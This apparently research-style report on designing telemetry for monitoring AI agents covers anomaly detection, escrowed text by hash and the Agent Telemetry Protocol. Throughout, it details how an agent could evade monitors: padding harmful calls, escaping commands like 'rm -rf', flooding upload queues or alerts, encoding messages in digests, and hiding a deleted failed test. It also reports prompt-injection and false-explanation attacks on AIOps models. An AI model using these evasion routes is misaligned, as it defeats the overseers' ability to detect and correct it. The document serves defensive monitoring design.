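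In the main experiment, Forrest and colleagues sent 112 artificial messages through sendmail, a mail server, and recorded over 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, these produced a database of only about 1,500 entries, although the operating system offered about 180 different calls. Ordinary runs of other programs, such as a web server and a file-transfer program, differed from sendmail's database by about 5% to 32%. The method also detected several common intrusions through sendmail and lpr, a printing program.

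Sendmail's own runs produced no mismatches, but the team had built the database from those runs, so this result is weak evidence about false alarms. In a later study, *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998), Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji collected normal behaviour from live use as well as artificial tests. Another, *Learning Patterns from Unix Process Execution Traces for Intrusion Detection* (1997), applied machine learning to the sequences and separated every abnormal sendmail run from the normal ones in its test data, though it describes these results as preliminary.

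Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji (2008) explain in their review of this research, *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring*, that they left out the arguments to keep the method fast enough to watch every running program. They found that six calls was a good minimum sequence length. Many of the anomalies were harmless faults, such as failed print jobs and mail loops. Normal behaviour also varied greatly between sites. Only 29% of the distinct lpr sequences recorded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology appeared in the profile from the University of New Mexico.

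The method works on servers because they repeat a limited set of tasks, and it will probably work less well on AI agents. Forrest and colleagues note that earlier systems, which profiled human users, drew criticism for high false positive rates caused by users' erratic behavior. A general-purpose agent is more like a human user than like a mail server. It may also make only a few dozen tool calls in a session, while a server can make millions of system calls in a short time. The method would suit an agent with one routine job better.

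The missing arguments also help an attacker who knows how the monitor works. Wagner and Dean, whose work the review discusses, proposed hiding an attack inside a normal-looking sequence. The attacker pads the harmful calls with others that have no effect, because their arguments are useless or the attacker ignores their results. An agent could do the same by reading files it doesn't need between harmful steps.

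On Unix, the attacker had to inject code into the program and know precisely what was normal on that machine, which limited the trick's use. An agent already chooses its own tool calls, so it doesn't have to inject anything. It would still have to guess what the monitor classifies as normal, and a one-way link would give it no feedback on its guesses.

Including the arguments makes such padding harder to disguise. Before the 1996 study, Fink, Levitt and Ko had written formal specifications of the system calls and arguments that a program may use. Their approach can catch a normal call with a forbidden argument, but someone has to write a specification for each program, and the monitor has to interpret the arguments, which the opaque blob was meant to avoid.

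### Opening the arguments later

An opaque blob only postpones parsing. To find out what the agent did, someone eventually has to open it with a program that understands its contents, and those contents often mix several languages. Suppose an agent removes failed test results from a database with this call:

`{"command":"sqlite3 runs.db \"DELETE FROM tests WHERE passed=0\""}`

A program that looks for deleted results has to decode the JSON, split the command by the shell's rules and then parse the last part as SQL, a language for querying databases. Each step has its own rules for quotation marks and special characters. Even correct parsing is sometimes not enough, because a command such as `rm -rf "$D"` deletes whatever folder the variable D refers to, and the command doesn't contain D's value.

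Copying the blob unchanged can also let the agent choose how its JSON is written. Models commonly write tool arguments as JSON text, and a recorder that copies this text keeps any escapes and repeated keys. The agent could write `\u0072m -rf` to hide the command from a search for "rm -rf", or include two "command" fields so that the harness and the monitor might read different ones.

To prevent this, the recorder can write the arguments in a canonical encoding after the harness has decoded them. The blob then contains what the tool received. The agent's original bytes may be useful evidence of an attempt to deceive the monitor, so the recorder could keep them in a separate blob.

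Postponing the parsing is still worthwhile if the monitor opens few blobs. The receiver must run continuously, and a crash there could lose records. An analyst can open a copy of a blob on a machine with no network connection and no permission to change the archive, where a crash interrupts the analysis but leaves the records intact. But if the alarm software opens every blob on arrival, the monitor needs the JSON, shell and SQL parsers anyway, and numbering the tools only saves it from parsing their names.

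### Typed fields taken from the arguments

As a compromise, the recorder can extract a few facts from the arguments and send them as typed fields, each with a fixed size and a fixed set of values. For the example call, they might look like this:

| Field | Possible values | Value for `rm -rf build/ logs/` |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Read, write, delete, run, send or unknown | Delete |
| Path classes | Any of build output, source code, logs, credentials, other project files, system files, other or unknown | Build output and logs |
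| Destination | None, internal, approved external, other external or unknown | None |
| Number of paths | 0 to 255 | 2 |
| Bytes sent elsewhere | 0 to 4,294,967,295 | 0 |

The operation and the destination need three bits each, and the eight path classes need one bit each. With eight bits for the number of paths and 32 for the byte count, the total is 54 bits, which fits in seven bytes. The monitor only has to check that each value is in its permitted range. If the operator allows this task to delete only build output, the monitor can raise an alarm about any other deletion without reading the command.

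The destination and byte count would help the monitor detect data theft. Sending 200 bytes to an approved documentation site is probably a search, while sending 40 megabytes to an unknown address deserves attention. The agent could evade a size threshold by sending the data in small pieces, so the monitor should also add up the bytes over the whole session.

The recorder can easily fill in these fields for a narrow tool, such as a "read file" tool, which may take only a path. For a shell command, the recorder would have to parse the shell's grammar and look up the values of its variables. Monitoring the system calls that the command makes as it runs is more reliable. By the time `rm` makes the system call to delete something, the shell has already replaced every variable with its value. This method also covers scripts that keep running in the background.

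One command can make thousands of system calls, so a recorder that watches them has to summarise them before sending anything. This information is available only once the command is running, so it belongs in the record of the result. If a background script keeps running after that record is sent, the recorder has to send more.

The recorder should also classify each path by the final location the operating system finds, not by the text the agent wrote. The path `build/../logs/` begins with "build/" but refers to the logs folder, because two dots mean the folder above. A link inside the build folder can also lead outside it.

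All this code handles input that the agent controls, but it runs on the recorder's side of the link, so typed fields move part of the parse surface from the monitor to the recorder. That could make things worse overall, since every format depends on the recorder to keep accurate records. It is safer to run the extraction in a separate program that has few permissions and can return only the seven bytes. An attacker who takes over that program can still supply false values, but shouldn't be able to alter the sequence numbers or the stored arguments.

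When the extraction program can't classify a call, it should report "unknown" instead of guessing. An agent might deliberately write commands that produce this value, so the monitor should count how often it occurs. Sending the original arguments as a blob next to the fields lets investigators correct mistakes later and ask questions the fields don't cover.

### Who controls the table

The operator should control the table, not the agent or a tool supplier, because whoever controls it decides what each number means. If an agent could replace the program behind "read file" with one that deletes files, the monitor would receive a 1, the number for "read file", each time a file was deleted. The table should therefore link each number to a specific version of a program, and the recorder should check that the program matches that version before using the number.

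Updates to the table can cause similar errors without any attack. Suppose a new table drops the shell and moves "fetch web page" from 4 to 3. A monitor that still has the old table will report web requests as shell commands. No syntax check can catch the mistake, because 3 is valid in both tables. Investigators who read an old record with the new table will mistake shell commands for web requests.

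Operators can avoid this by never reusing a number, even after its tool is discontinued. An out-of-date table may then lack some entries, but the entries it has will still be correct. The recorder should also send the table's version at the start of each session, and repeat it in case the link loses the first copy. As with any change to the format, operators have to update the monitor first.

Tokenised logging is a working example of numbered messages. Small devices have little memory, so storing and sending full sentences for their logs is wasteful. Pigweed, a Google collection of open-source software for such devices, includes a tokeniser that replaces the fixed part of each log message with a 32-bit number, called a token. It works as follows:

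1. While the developers' computer compiles the program, the tokeniser calculates a token from each fixed string with a hash function.
2. It leaves the strings out of the finished program and collects them in a database.
3. The running device sends or stores the token along with any arguments.
4. A program on another computer looks up the token in the database and restores the readable message.

In Pigweed's example, this reduces the space used in the program from 41 bytes to 4 and makes the encoded message about 70% smaller. The device doesn't need a reply, so the method would also work over a one-way link.

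Pigweed's guide tells developers to keep the database in version control with the program's source code and have each build add new strings to it. Because each token comes from its string, nobody has to assign numbers, and an unchanged string keeps its token across versions.

Tokens made this way can collide, meaning two strings get the same token. If the hash function spreads its values evenly, the chance of any collision is about one in two million among 64 tool names and about 1.2% among 10,000 log messages. Deliberate collisions are a bigger concern for agent telemetry. There are only about 4.3 billion possible tokens, so a supplier could use an ordinary computer to find a name for a harmful tool that has the same token as a trusted tool's name. Numbers assigned by the operator don't have this weakness.

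Tokenising a message doesn't shorten any free text in it. According to Pigweed, string arguments pass through one-to-one, without tokenisation. For example, a token can replace the fixed words "Deleted folder", but the folder's name still follows in full.

The program that restores the messages also uses the fixed string to determine whether an argument is a number or text. With the wrong database, it could decode both the message and its arguments incorrectly. A receiver that treats arguments as opaque blobs avoids this risk because it needs only their length to copy them.

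### Tools that appear while the agent runs

A fixed table works best when the operator knows every tool in advance. Many agents now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for getting tools from outside servers. A server can offer tools the operator has never seen, and its tool list can change during a session.

The recorder has to number MCP tools by tool name, because numbering them by method name would give every tool the same number. In an example from Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), the request has the method name "tools/call", and the tool name, "get-weather", is in a separate field. The table should also identify the server, because two servers may offer different tools under the same name.

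The recorder and the monitor can handle an unlisted tool in several ways:

| Response to an unlisted tool | What happens to the call | What the monitor receives |
|---|---|---|
| The harness refuses it | It does not run | A record of the attempt |
| The recorder leaves it out | It runs | Nothing |
| The recorder sends an unlisted number, which the monitor rejects | It runs | A quarantined record |
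| The recorder sends 0 for "other" | It runs | The time and the arguments, but not the tool's identity |
| The recorder assigns a temporary number | It runs | The time, the arguments and a way to tell new tools apart |

Refusing the call gives the operator the most control and is sensible where an agent has access to valuable systems. Leaving the call out of the telemetry is the worst choice, because the agent could escape monitoring by moving its work to a new tool. Rejecting the record preserves the evidence, but the monitor would have to treat an ordinary call as damage. It should reject only records with numbers outside the agreed range, which indicate a faulty recorder or mismatched tables.

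A reserved number for "other" lets the monitor process every call with the same parser. OpenTelemetry has a comparable fallback for errors, the value `_OTHER`, although it also allows programs to define their own values. But with a single "other" number, a browser, a payment service and a file-deletion tool would all look alike, and an agent that used only unlisted tools would produce only zeros. The monitor should therefore report the first call to an unlisted tool in each session and track the share of calls that go to such tools.

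The table could preserve more information by reserving 48 to 63 as temporary numbers for tools that appear during a session. When the agent first uses a new tool, the recorder sends a declaration containing a number, such as 48, and a blob with the server's name and the tool's definition. Later calls to that tool also carry 48, so the monitor can count them and follow their order. Since the link may lose the declaration, the recorder should repeat it from time to time. In the next session, 48 may refer to a different tool. If more than 16 new tools appear in a session, the recorder has to send 0 for the rest.

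A language model that monitors the agent shouldn't read these declarations automatically. The server's owner writes the names and descriptions of its tools and could include instructions aimed at the model. It is safer for a person to examine a new tool before adding it to the permanent table under a name the operator chooses.

### What OpenTelemetry records about tool calls

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI make a partly similar choice. They separate the tool's name from its arguments and leave the arguments out by default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines these fields for the execution of a tool:

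| Field | Requirement | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Operation name | Required | "execute_tool" for a tool call |
| Tool name | Recommended | Text, such as "Flights" |
| Call identifier | Recommended if available | Text that identifies this call |
| Tool type | Recommended if available | Function, extension or datastore |
| Tool description | Recommended if available | Free text |
| Arguments | Opt-in | Normally an object with named fields |
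| Result | Opt-in | Normally an object with named fields |

By default, a monitor of the example session would receive a record that the agent used the shell, but not the command itself. OpenTelemetry advises caution for privacy reasons, since arguments and results may contain sensitive information. It doesn't present the default as protection for the monitor, and some of the details would not suit that purpose.

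The conventions recommend including the tool description when it is available. For an MCP tool, this is prose supplied by the server's owner, so a default record can omit the agent's words and still show its reader text from an outside party. The tool's name is also text and doesn't have to come from a fixed list.

The conventions also call for the arguments to be recorded as a structured object rather than an opaque blob. If the recorder has only a serialised string, it should try to decode it. Where the software doesn't support structured fields, the recorder may write the arguments as a JSON string. A general-purpose receiver therefore has to accept both forms, and both can contain nested data. This makes it easier for an engineer to search for calls with a particular argument, but it requires the monitor to parse what the agent wrote.

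The conventions are still changing. Greptime reports that version 1.41 made the tool's name a required part of the record's name, so software that uses record names has to handle it there too. According to Wang (2026), writing for the software company TrueFoundry, OpenTelemetry moved its conventions for generative AI and MCP to a separate repository in June 2026. The repository marked them as in development and had no official release by August 21. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the project's old list of fields, now marks the tool name, arguments and result as moved, but still describes the arguments as an object.

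An operator whose harness already produces these records can convert them before they cross the one-way link. The converter replaces the server and tool name with a number, drops the description, and writes the arguments as a blob in a canonical encoding. If OpenTelemetry renames a field, the operator must update the converter, but the monitor's parser can stay the same.

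## Raw text held in escrow and referenced by hash

With escrow, the recorder puts the raw text in a separate store and sends the monitor a hash of it. The monitor can then detect any later change to the text without holding a copy. An opaque blob, by contrast, is kept in the monitor's own storage, where a badly written program or a later change of settings could open it.

### From the text to its digest

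For a piece of text such as the agent's reasoning in the example session, the recorder takes four steps:

1. It fixes the exact bytes, here 86 of them.
2. It runs them through a hash function such as SHA-256, which always returns 32 bytes.
3. It writes the same bytes to the escrow store.
4. It sends the usual 16-byte record, followed by the digest, one byte for the type of content and one byte for the retention class.

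The recorder should store exactly the bytes it hashed, because two texts that differ in a single bit have unrelated digests. Many text tools add a newline to the end of a file. If the store did this to `rm -rf build/ logs/`, the text would later fail its check, and it would look as if someone had tampered with the archive even though no one had.

Redaction also has to come before hashing. In *Agent-Native Telemetry*, the programs that produce records remove or disguise personal data before signing, so the digest matches only the redacted version. A recorder that must keep both versions can store them separately, each with its own digest.

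The type byte lets whoever opens the text choose the right parser without guessing from the text's first few bytes. The retention class determines how long the store must keep the text, for example 30 days, a year, or until an investigator releases it. The recorder sets both values by fixed rules, without input from the agent.

The digest and the two codes add 34 bytes to each record, however long the text is:

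| Text | Bytes added if the recorder sends the text | Bytes added with escrow |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | 29 | 34 |
| Agent's reasoning | 86 | 34 |
| Command | 19 | 34 |
| Tool output of one megabyte | 1,000,000 | 34 |

A SHA-256 digest alone is longer than the command or the user's message. The whole example session takes 166 bytes with escrow and 198 with the text included. Escrow saves a lot of space only when texts are long.

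Shortening the digest would be a mistake. With an 8-byte digest, someone who tried about five billion texts would probably find two with the same digest. An agent could prepare such a pair, one text harmless and the other harmful, and an accomplice with access to the store could swap them. With all 32 bytes, the search would take roughly 2¹²⁸ attempts, and nobody has published two texts with the same SHA-256 digest.

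### What the monitor can learn from a digest

If someone later produces a text and claims it is the agent's reasoning, the monitor can hash it and compare the result with the digest it received. If an employee has removed "so the failed test is not seen" from the stored reasoning, the hashes won't match, and the monitor can tell that the text was changed but not what was changed.

Digests also show when texts are equal. Forty tool results in a row with the same digest suggest that the agent is stuck in a loop. An operator can hash known texts, such as an approved test script, in advance and recognise them when their digests appear.

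A one-way link helps protect this evidence because nobody on the agent's side can recall or edit a digest after it crosses, though someone on the monitor's side still could. In the record format of Shah and Kathrotia, each record includes a hash of the previous one, so a change to an old record breaks the link to the next. An insider could hide the change by recomputing every later hash, unless an outside party already holds a recent hash from the chain. Shah and Kathrotia cite the Agent Flight Recorder, a system that can publish such hashes on a public ledger.

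The digest doesn't encode the text's meaning, so the monitor can't use it to search for keywords or find near-matches. A valid digest also doesn't show that the text is true. In the Hugging Face incident, the transcripts with faked command output would have had valid digests.

A valid digest doesn't guarantee that the text still exists, and a lost text can't be rebuilt from its 32-byte digest. *Agent-Native Telemetry* assumes that an attacker may control the text store, and warns that stored text may be unavailable even when its digest is intact.

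### Guessing a short text, and how to prevent it

Escrow is often meant both to protect the monitor from the agent and to keep private text from the monitor's staff. A plain digest hides short text poorly, because anyone who has the digest can hash a list of likely texts and look for a match.

If a command prints nothing, the SHA-256 digest of its output always begins with e3b0c442, so a reader who has seen that digest before will recognise it. A reader can also recover a "yes" or "no" answer from its hash in at most two guesses, and a four-digit code in at most 10,000.

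The example command would not be much safer. Someone who suspected a deletion could try "rm -rf" with every pair of names from a list of 1,000 common folder names. That makes about a million candidates, and a laptop can hash millions of short texts per second. The record also gives the length, 19 bytes, which rules out most candidates before the search begins.

A random salt prevents someone from confirming a guess at the text by hashing it. The recorder generates 16 random bytes for each text, hashes the salt and the text together, and stores the salt with the text in escrow. A guesser would also have to find the right salt out of 2¹²⁸ possibilities. When someone opens the escrow, the store supplies both the text and the salt, so they can recompute the hash and compare it with the recorded one.

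Password databases usually keep the salt beside the digest. The salt then stops attackers from using tables computed in advance, but not from guessing one password at a time. In escrow, by contrast, the monitor must not receive the salt until the text is opened, or it could guess the text as easily as if there were no salt.

The salt also stops the agent from controlling the digest. Without it, an agent with a shell could try different wordings until the digest began with bytes it had chosen. Setting two bytes would take about 65,000 attempts, and many such texts could carry a message to anyone who reads the digests. If the recorder adds a secret salt after the agent has finished writing, the agent can't predict the digest.

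A keyed hash, typically HMAC, mixes in one secret key instead of a new salt for each text. People without the key can't test their guesses, but equal texts still have equal digests. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for fixed identifiers, such as those of text segments and cached data. These identifiers can come from sets small enough to guess, and an auditor must be able to match them across records. The full text that a reviewer might need, such as tool arguments and raw transcripts, goes into an access-controlled or encrypted store.

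| Digest | Who can test guesses | Can the monitor see repeated texts? | Secret to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SHA-256 | Anyone with the digest | Yes | None |
| Salted | Only someone who can open the escrow | No | A salt for each text |
| Keyed | Anyone with the key | Yes, under the same key | One key |

If the key leaks, an attacker can test guesses at the original text against every digest made with it, and if the operator loses it, nobody can check the texts against their digests. Using a new key for each session limits the damage to that session, but the monitor can then match texts only within a session.

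Neither method hides the length of the text. A two-byte answer is probably "no" and a three-byte answer "yes". The recorder can send a rounded size and keep the exact length in escrow.

### Where to keep the text when the monitor cannot ask for it

Escrow designs normally let the reader request a text. *Agent-Native Telemetry* describes the Agent Telemetry Protocol (ATP), in which an AI agent that diagnoses server faults requests a stored text by its identifier. A gateway checks the digest and delivers the text. The sender keeps each batch of records until the collector acknowledges it. A one-way link allows neither the request nor the acknowledgement.

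ATP has a second feature that doesn't carry over well. A machine can save storage by holding diagnostic text only briefly and uploading it when there is a change of state or a broken rule. In agent oversight, that trigger would have to fire on the agent's side, before the monitor had examined anything. The shell in the example session reported success, so a rule that saved text only after errors would have let the incriminating reasoning expire.

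One solution is to send every text across the link into a sealed store on the monitor's side. The store's receiver copies the bytes by length without parsing them, and neither the alarm software nor the analysts may read them. Because all the text still crosses the link, the digests add traffic instead of reducing it.

Ordinary text takes little bandwidth to send. A session of a million tokens is roughly four megabytes of English. A thousand such sessions a day would produce about four gigabytes, an average of less than 0.4 megabits per second.

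Shah and Kathrotia estimate that an agent operating a graphical interface produces hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes of screenshots across a thousand recorded transfers. Screenshots can't be fetched again later, because the screen will have changed. Cropping them or storing only the changes between frames reduces the volume.

Encryption protects the sealed text better than file permissions do. The recorder encrypts each text with a public key, and an inspector keeps the matching private key offline. The recorder keeps no secret that could decrypt earlier texts, so an attacker who takes it over can't read them. The encrypted bytes also look random, so the agent can't choose the byte sequences that a virus scanner scans. The recorder should also send a checksum of the encrypted bytes so the store can detect damage without decrypting anything.

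The other solution is to leave the text at the source. An inspector goes there in person, or connects through a separate channel, with a list of digests to check. This needs little traffic and keeps users' data in place. But the text lasts only as long as the source keeps it, and people at the source learn from each visit which sessions look suspicious.

The two arrangements give different people the power to withhold or destroy evidence:

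| Who or what | Sealed store on the monitor's side | Text kept at the source |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that breaks into the source's machines | Can stop new texts from leaving, but cannot reach those already sent | Can destroy any text it can reach |
| The source's operator | Can withhold new texts by changing the recorder | Can delete texts, or delay and refuse inspections |
| The monitor's operator | Can delete texts | Cannot reach the texts, but can delete the digests needed to check them |
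| The holder of the private key | Can refuse to decrypt, or lose the key | The same, if the store is encrypted |
| A fault on the link | Can lose a text | Can lose a digest, but not the text |

Digests don't prevent anyone from destroying the stored text, but they let an inspector detect that it is missing. The inspector still knows when the agent wrote the text and how long it was. A digest does not expose a dishonest recorder that stored false text from the start and hashed it correctly.

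When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, it depended on the transcripts that OpenAI selected. If METR had already held a hash of every session's transcript, it could have counted the transcripts it had not seen and chosen some of them itself.

For text, pushing everything is usually better, since the party being examined can't destroy text that has already arrived. Keeping a second copy at the source for a few weeks takes little storage and protects against loss in transit. For screenshots, storage at the source may be the only practical option.

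The sealed store also has to delete text on time, because transcripts contain users' private data. It should delete the salt along with the text, so that nobody can recover the text by testing guesses against the digest. If the digest were unsalted, someone could recover a short text this way for as long as the monitor kept its records.

A text sometimes has to be kept longer than first planned. Shah and Kathrotia point out that if part of a session enters an agent's long-term memory, the store must keep that part for as long as the memory exists. The recorder can extend the retention period by sending a new record. The store should refuse any record that shortens the period, because an attacker who controlled the recorder could otherwise use the link to delete evidence.

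### Opening on an alert

Escrow also needs a rule for which texts to open, and the obvious one is to open a session's text when its other records look suspicious. If the typed fields for the example command showed that it deleted logs in a task limited to build output, the monitor could open the whole session and learn what happened from the 29-byte user message and the 86 bytes of reasoning.

Unsealing the text only after an alert uses readers' time well, but it can find misbehaviour only when there is evidence of it outside the text. The four numeric records alone would not trigger an alert for the example session, so the text would stay sealed until its retention period ended.

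Alerts also give the agent some control over what people read. An agent that can guess the alert rules can keep its text closed by not triggering them. An agent that wants a monitor to read a persuasive or malicious message can break a minor rule on purpose. It could also cause so many alerts that readers run out of time, and Shah and Kathrotia list such flooding among the problems their design does not solve.

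### Opening at random

Random opening avoids these problems because the choice of text doesn't depend on anything the agent did, but finding rare misbehaviour takes many openings.

Let *f* be the fraction of texts that are bad. A text chosen at random is clean with probability 1 − *f*. If the monitor opens *n* texts independently, the probability that all of them are clean is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The probability of meeting at least one bad text is therefore

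1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

To reach 95%, the monitor needs (1 − *f*)ⁿ to be at most 0.05, so *n* must be at least log 0.05 / log(1 − *f*). If 1% of texts are bad, the monitor must open at least 299. When *f* is small, the minimum *n* is about 3/*f*.

| Fraction of texts that are bad | Openings for a 95% chance | Openings for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
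| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The number of texts a reader must open to find a bad one depends on the share of texts that are bad and hardly at all on the size of the archive. For a small archive, the formula slightly underestimates the chance of finding one, because a reader who never opens the same text twice leaves a higher share of bad texts among the rest with each clean text opened. If 10 texts out of 1,000 are bad, opening 299 different texts gives about a 97% chance of finding at least one of them.

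Readers may not recognise every bad text they open. If they recognise a fraction *r*, *fr* replaces *f* in the formula. With *f* at 1% and *r* at 50%, 299 openings give a 78% chance of detecting at least one bad text, and a 95% chance requires 598. The ready-made models that Feng and colleagues tested missed many omissions, so 50% is not a pessimistic assumption.

Whole sessions are a better unit for the monitor to sample than single texts, because they require almost the same amount of reading and also give the reader the context, including the user's request. Suppose 1% of sessions are bad, each session has 500 texts, and only one text in a bad session shows the problem. Then 0.002% of all texts are bad, and the monitor must open about 150,000 texts for a 95% chance of finding at least one bad text. Sampling whole sessions gives the same chance with 299 sessions, or 149,500 texts.

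If all 299 texts are clean, the monitor can be fairly confident that less than 1% of the archive is bad. But it has learned very little about rare disasters, because a single catastrophic text in an archive of a million has only a 0.03% chance of being among the 299.

The draw has to happen after the digests arrive, with random numbers that nobody at the source can predict. This is easy with a sealed store on the monitor's side, and the agent never learns which texts people read. If the inspection happens at the source, the operator sees the list of selected texts and might claim that an awkward one was lost. The inspector should therefore count every missing or altered text as a finding. If missing texts counted as clean, an operator could pass any inspection by deleting the bad ones.

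Random draws complement alerts because they can reveal kinds of misbehaviour that no alert covers. The monitor should keep the two sets of results separate, because texts opened on an alert are more likely than average to show misbehaviour and would inflate the estimate of how common it is.

### External storage in OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry gives developers three options for handling a model's input and output text. By default, they don't record it. They can also attach it to the telemetry, which OpenTelemetry considers best suited to settings such as pre-release testing. For production systems with a lot of telemetry or sensitive data, it recommends storing the text externally and recording references to it. Separate storage lets an operator give engineers access to timings and errors but not to users' conversations.

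The conventions leave storage to a hook, which is application code that receives the text and uploads it. The harness should call the hook even for operations that sampling leaves out of the telemetry. As of April 2026, the conventions had no common format for the references, only a note that someone should document one. The conventions' new repository may now include one.

According to OpenTelemetry's *OpenAI Instrumentation*, the project's Python software can already upload prompts and replies to a local folder or a cloud store and record their addresses in two fields, using its own format. This keeps the text out of the main telemetry, but an address is weaker evidence than a digest because someone with write access to the cloud store can replace a file without changing its address.

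OpenTelemetry's release notes describe one case in which the software does use a hash. It names the file of system instructions (the operator's standing orders to the model) after their SHA-256 digest. The software can then check whether the file already exists, which is useful when many sessions share the same instructions. Anyone can also verify the file's contents against its name. But because the hash is plain, someone who sees only the file name can check a guess about which instructions the model received.

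The upload code is designed to keep the application running, even if some text is lost. OpenTelemetry's *GenAI Util* documents a queue with a default limit of 20 uploads, and new uploads are dropped when it is full. If the hook fails, the software logs the error and continues. This is sensible for debugging, but in oversight, an agent could prevent the text of an action from being stored by first filling the queue with a burst of calls.

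An escrow recorder should pause the agent until it has saved the text locally. If it can't save the text, it should send the monitor a record of the failure, with the digest, to show that the text is missing from the archive. Pausing slows the agent, so an operator who can't allow the delay will have gaps in the evidence.

Shah and Kathrotia's design is closer to escrow in this respect, because each record pairs a pointer to the stored text with a hash of its contents. In their tests, records averaged 524 bytes, so a thousand transfers take about half a megabyte. Seven of the eight kinds of record took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds to check and write. The stored text therefore takes up most of the space, and hashing adds very little delay. The design assumes that nobody has compromised the harness and that the operator can't rewrite the store, so it doesn't settle who should hold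 the text.

### The Agent Telemetry Protocol and its tests

ATP reverses the usual roles, since an AI agent reads the telemetry and the watched system is a set of servers. It divides telemetry into four kinds of record:

- transitions, such as a service going from "ready" to "degraded"
- observations, such as a measurement of processor load
- relations, such as one service depending on another
- checkpoints, which sum up the current state so that a reader needn't replay the whole history.

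Longer text, such as error traces and the bodies of web requests, goes into a separate store. The record contains a reference to the text with an identifier, the media type, the length, a SHA-256 digest, a storage address and the retention class. In the four steps above, the recorder sends all of these except the identifier and the address. On a one-way link, the monitor cannot use the address, and the digest can serve as the identifier.

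Senders group the records into signed batches. They hash the records in pairs, then keep hashing the resulting digests in pairs until one remains. This structure, a Merkle tree, lets someone prove that one record belongs to a batch without showing the others. For a batch of 256 records, the proof needs eight digests. The signatures, batch headers and regular checkpoints add about 0.67 bytes per record.

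He and Yu tested ATP on two groups of cloud services with 120 artificial faults. The records averaged 18.4 bytes, compared with 512.4 for OpenTelemetry JSON. The ATP average covers the four kinds of record but excludes any text in separate storage, so it overstates the saving for a system that keeps a lot of text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed an average of 3,820 tokens per fault with ATP's most processed view of the data and 34,180 with JSON. The time to find the cause fell from 184 seconds to 46.

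Two other tests are more relevant to a one-way link. He and Yu altered stored records in 500 ways, by flipping bits, removing records and cutting off the end of the ledger. ATP detected every change, as expected from a correct implementation of hashes and signatures. In 30 further trials they dropped packets, and ATP reported a gap or a missing end each time. A gap shows up in the sequence numbers, but a missing end is harder to notice because no record follows it. ATP's collector therefore regularly publishes the highest sequence number it has accepted. On a one-way link, the recorder would have to send that number itself.

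The most striking result comes from a test of prompt injection. He and Yu hid 50 instructions in web request headers and error traces, such as one telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and report that everything was healthy. They counted how often the model obeyed and wrongly dismissed the fault:

| Telemetry | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text logs | 39 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
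| OpenTelemetry JSON | 31 of 50 | 33 of 50 |
| ATP, either view of the data | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

With ATP, Claude opened the stored text in only 2 of the 50 runs. In the other 48, it never received the malicious instruction. This is good evidence that a model can't obey text it doesn't receive, and that structured records were often sufficient to diagnose these server faults.

The results are little evidence of what happens once a model opens the text. In the two runs where Claude did so, ATP enclosed the text in markers that labelled it as untrusted, and Claude did not obey it. But if the markers had no effect and opened text misled Claude 62% of the time, as it did in JSON, there would still be about a 14% chance of seeing no failures in two openings. Claude also opened text in two runs with the other view of the data, but these involved the same set of 50 attacks, and four openings are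 very few. He and Yu describe the markers as a mitigation, not a formal guarantee.

Both models date from 2024, so their success rates may not apply to current models. The attacks also appeared only in the kinds of text that ATP stores separately. ATP's batches still contain service names as text, and an attacker who could name a service might put an instruction in the name.

A monitor of AI agents would probably open text more often than Claude did. A server's status and exit code show that it crashed, but an agent's reasoning may be the only place to tell a mistake from a cover-up.

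## When a language model reads the records

A verified parser can be guaranteed to copy the 86 bytes of reasoning in the example session correctly. A language model then interprets those bytes as words, and any field that can hold a sentence can also contain a lie or an instruction to the model.

Databases avoid a similar problem by accepting commands and data separately, so a customer's name can't become part of a query. The University of Illinois' *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026) explains that a language model, by contrast, processes its instructions and any untrusted content in the same natural-language context. An operator can label the agent's reasoning as untrusted, but the label is just more text in that context, and the model isn't guaranteed to respect it.

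Hostile text can come from a web page or file that the agent opened, or from the agent itself. Willison (2026) describes a report that OpenAI caught some of its models, during training, leaving instructions for themselves in the summaries that replace older parts of a long session. No outsider supplied that text, though the models were trying to influence their own later behaviour rather than a monitor.

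### Exposure under each format

The table counts the agent-written bytes of the example session that reach a model under each format.

| Format | Bytes the model reads at first | Bytes it reads after opening the stored text |
|---|---|---|
| Length-prefixed records | 105 | Nothing further to open |
| Printable ASCII only | 105 | Nothing further to open |
| Numbered tools with unread arguments | 86 | 105 |
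| Escrow by hash | 0 | 105 |

Length prefixes mark exact field boundaries, so the monitor's software can keep track of who wrote which words, but they don't reduce the exposure. A restricted alphabet removes hidden sentences but still allows plain English. Only escrow starts with zero exposure, which largely explains why no injection succeeded in the tests of the Agent Telemetry Protocol.

### False explanations in server telemetry

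Some companies use language models to diagnose and repair faults in their servers, a practice called AIOps. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an outsider could mislead such a model through the telemetry it reads. The attacker had no account on the system and did not know how it worked internally. They sent requests that caused errors, and the servers logged parts of those requests. The logged text gave a false cause for the errors and recommended a harmful repair, such as installing software from the attacker's own source.

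The tests covered three applications, two kinds of agent, two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs. Five runs of each combination made 180 trials, and the agent adopted the attacker's repair in 90% of them. Another model judged whether each attack had succeeded. The team checked 20 of its judgements by hand and found no mistakes.

When the team replaced the false explanations with ten standard injection texts, which are open commands to abandon the task, none succeeded. In more than half of those runs, the agent recognised the telemetry as malicious. These models had evidently learned to resist obvious commands but still accepted a plausible account of a fault.

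The same weakness could affect a monitor of AI agents. An agent that wanted to hide a failed test could write that the logs were out-of-date copies. Even a monitor that ignored every instruction in the text might believe this claim.

Commercial detectors were no better at catching the false explanations. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 missed all of them. DataSentinel, a research detector trained to handle attackers who adapt to it, missed 85%. None of the three raised a false alarm on clean text, but that is expected of detectors that flag so little.

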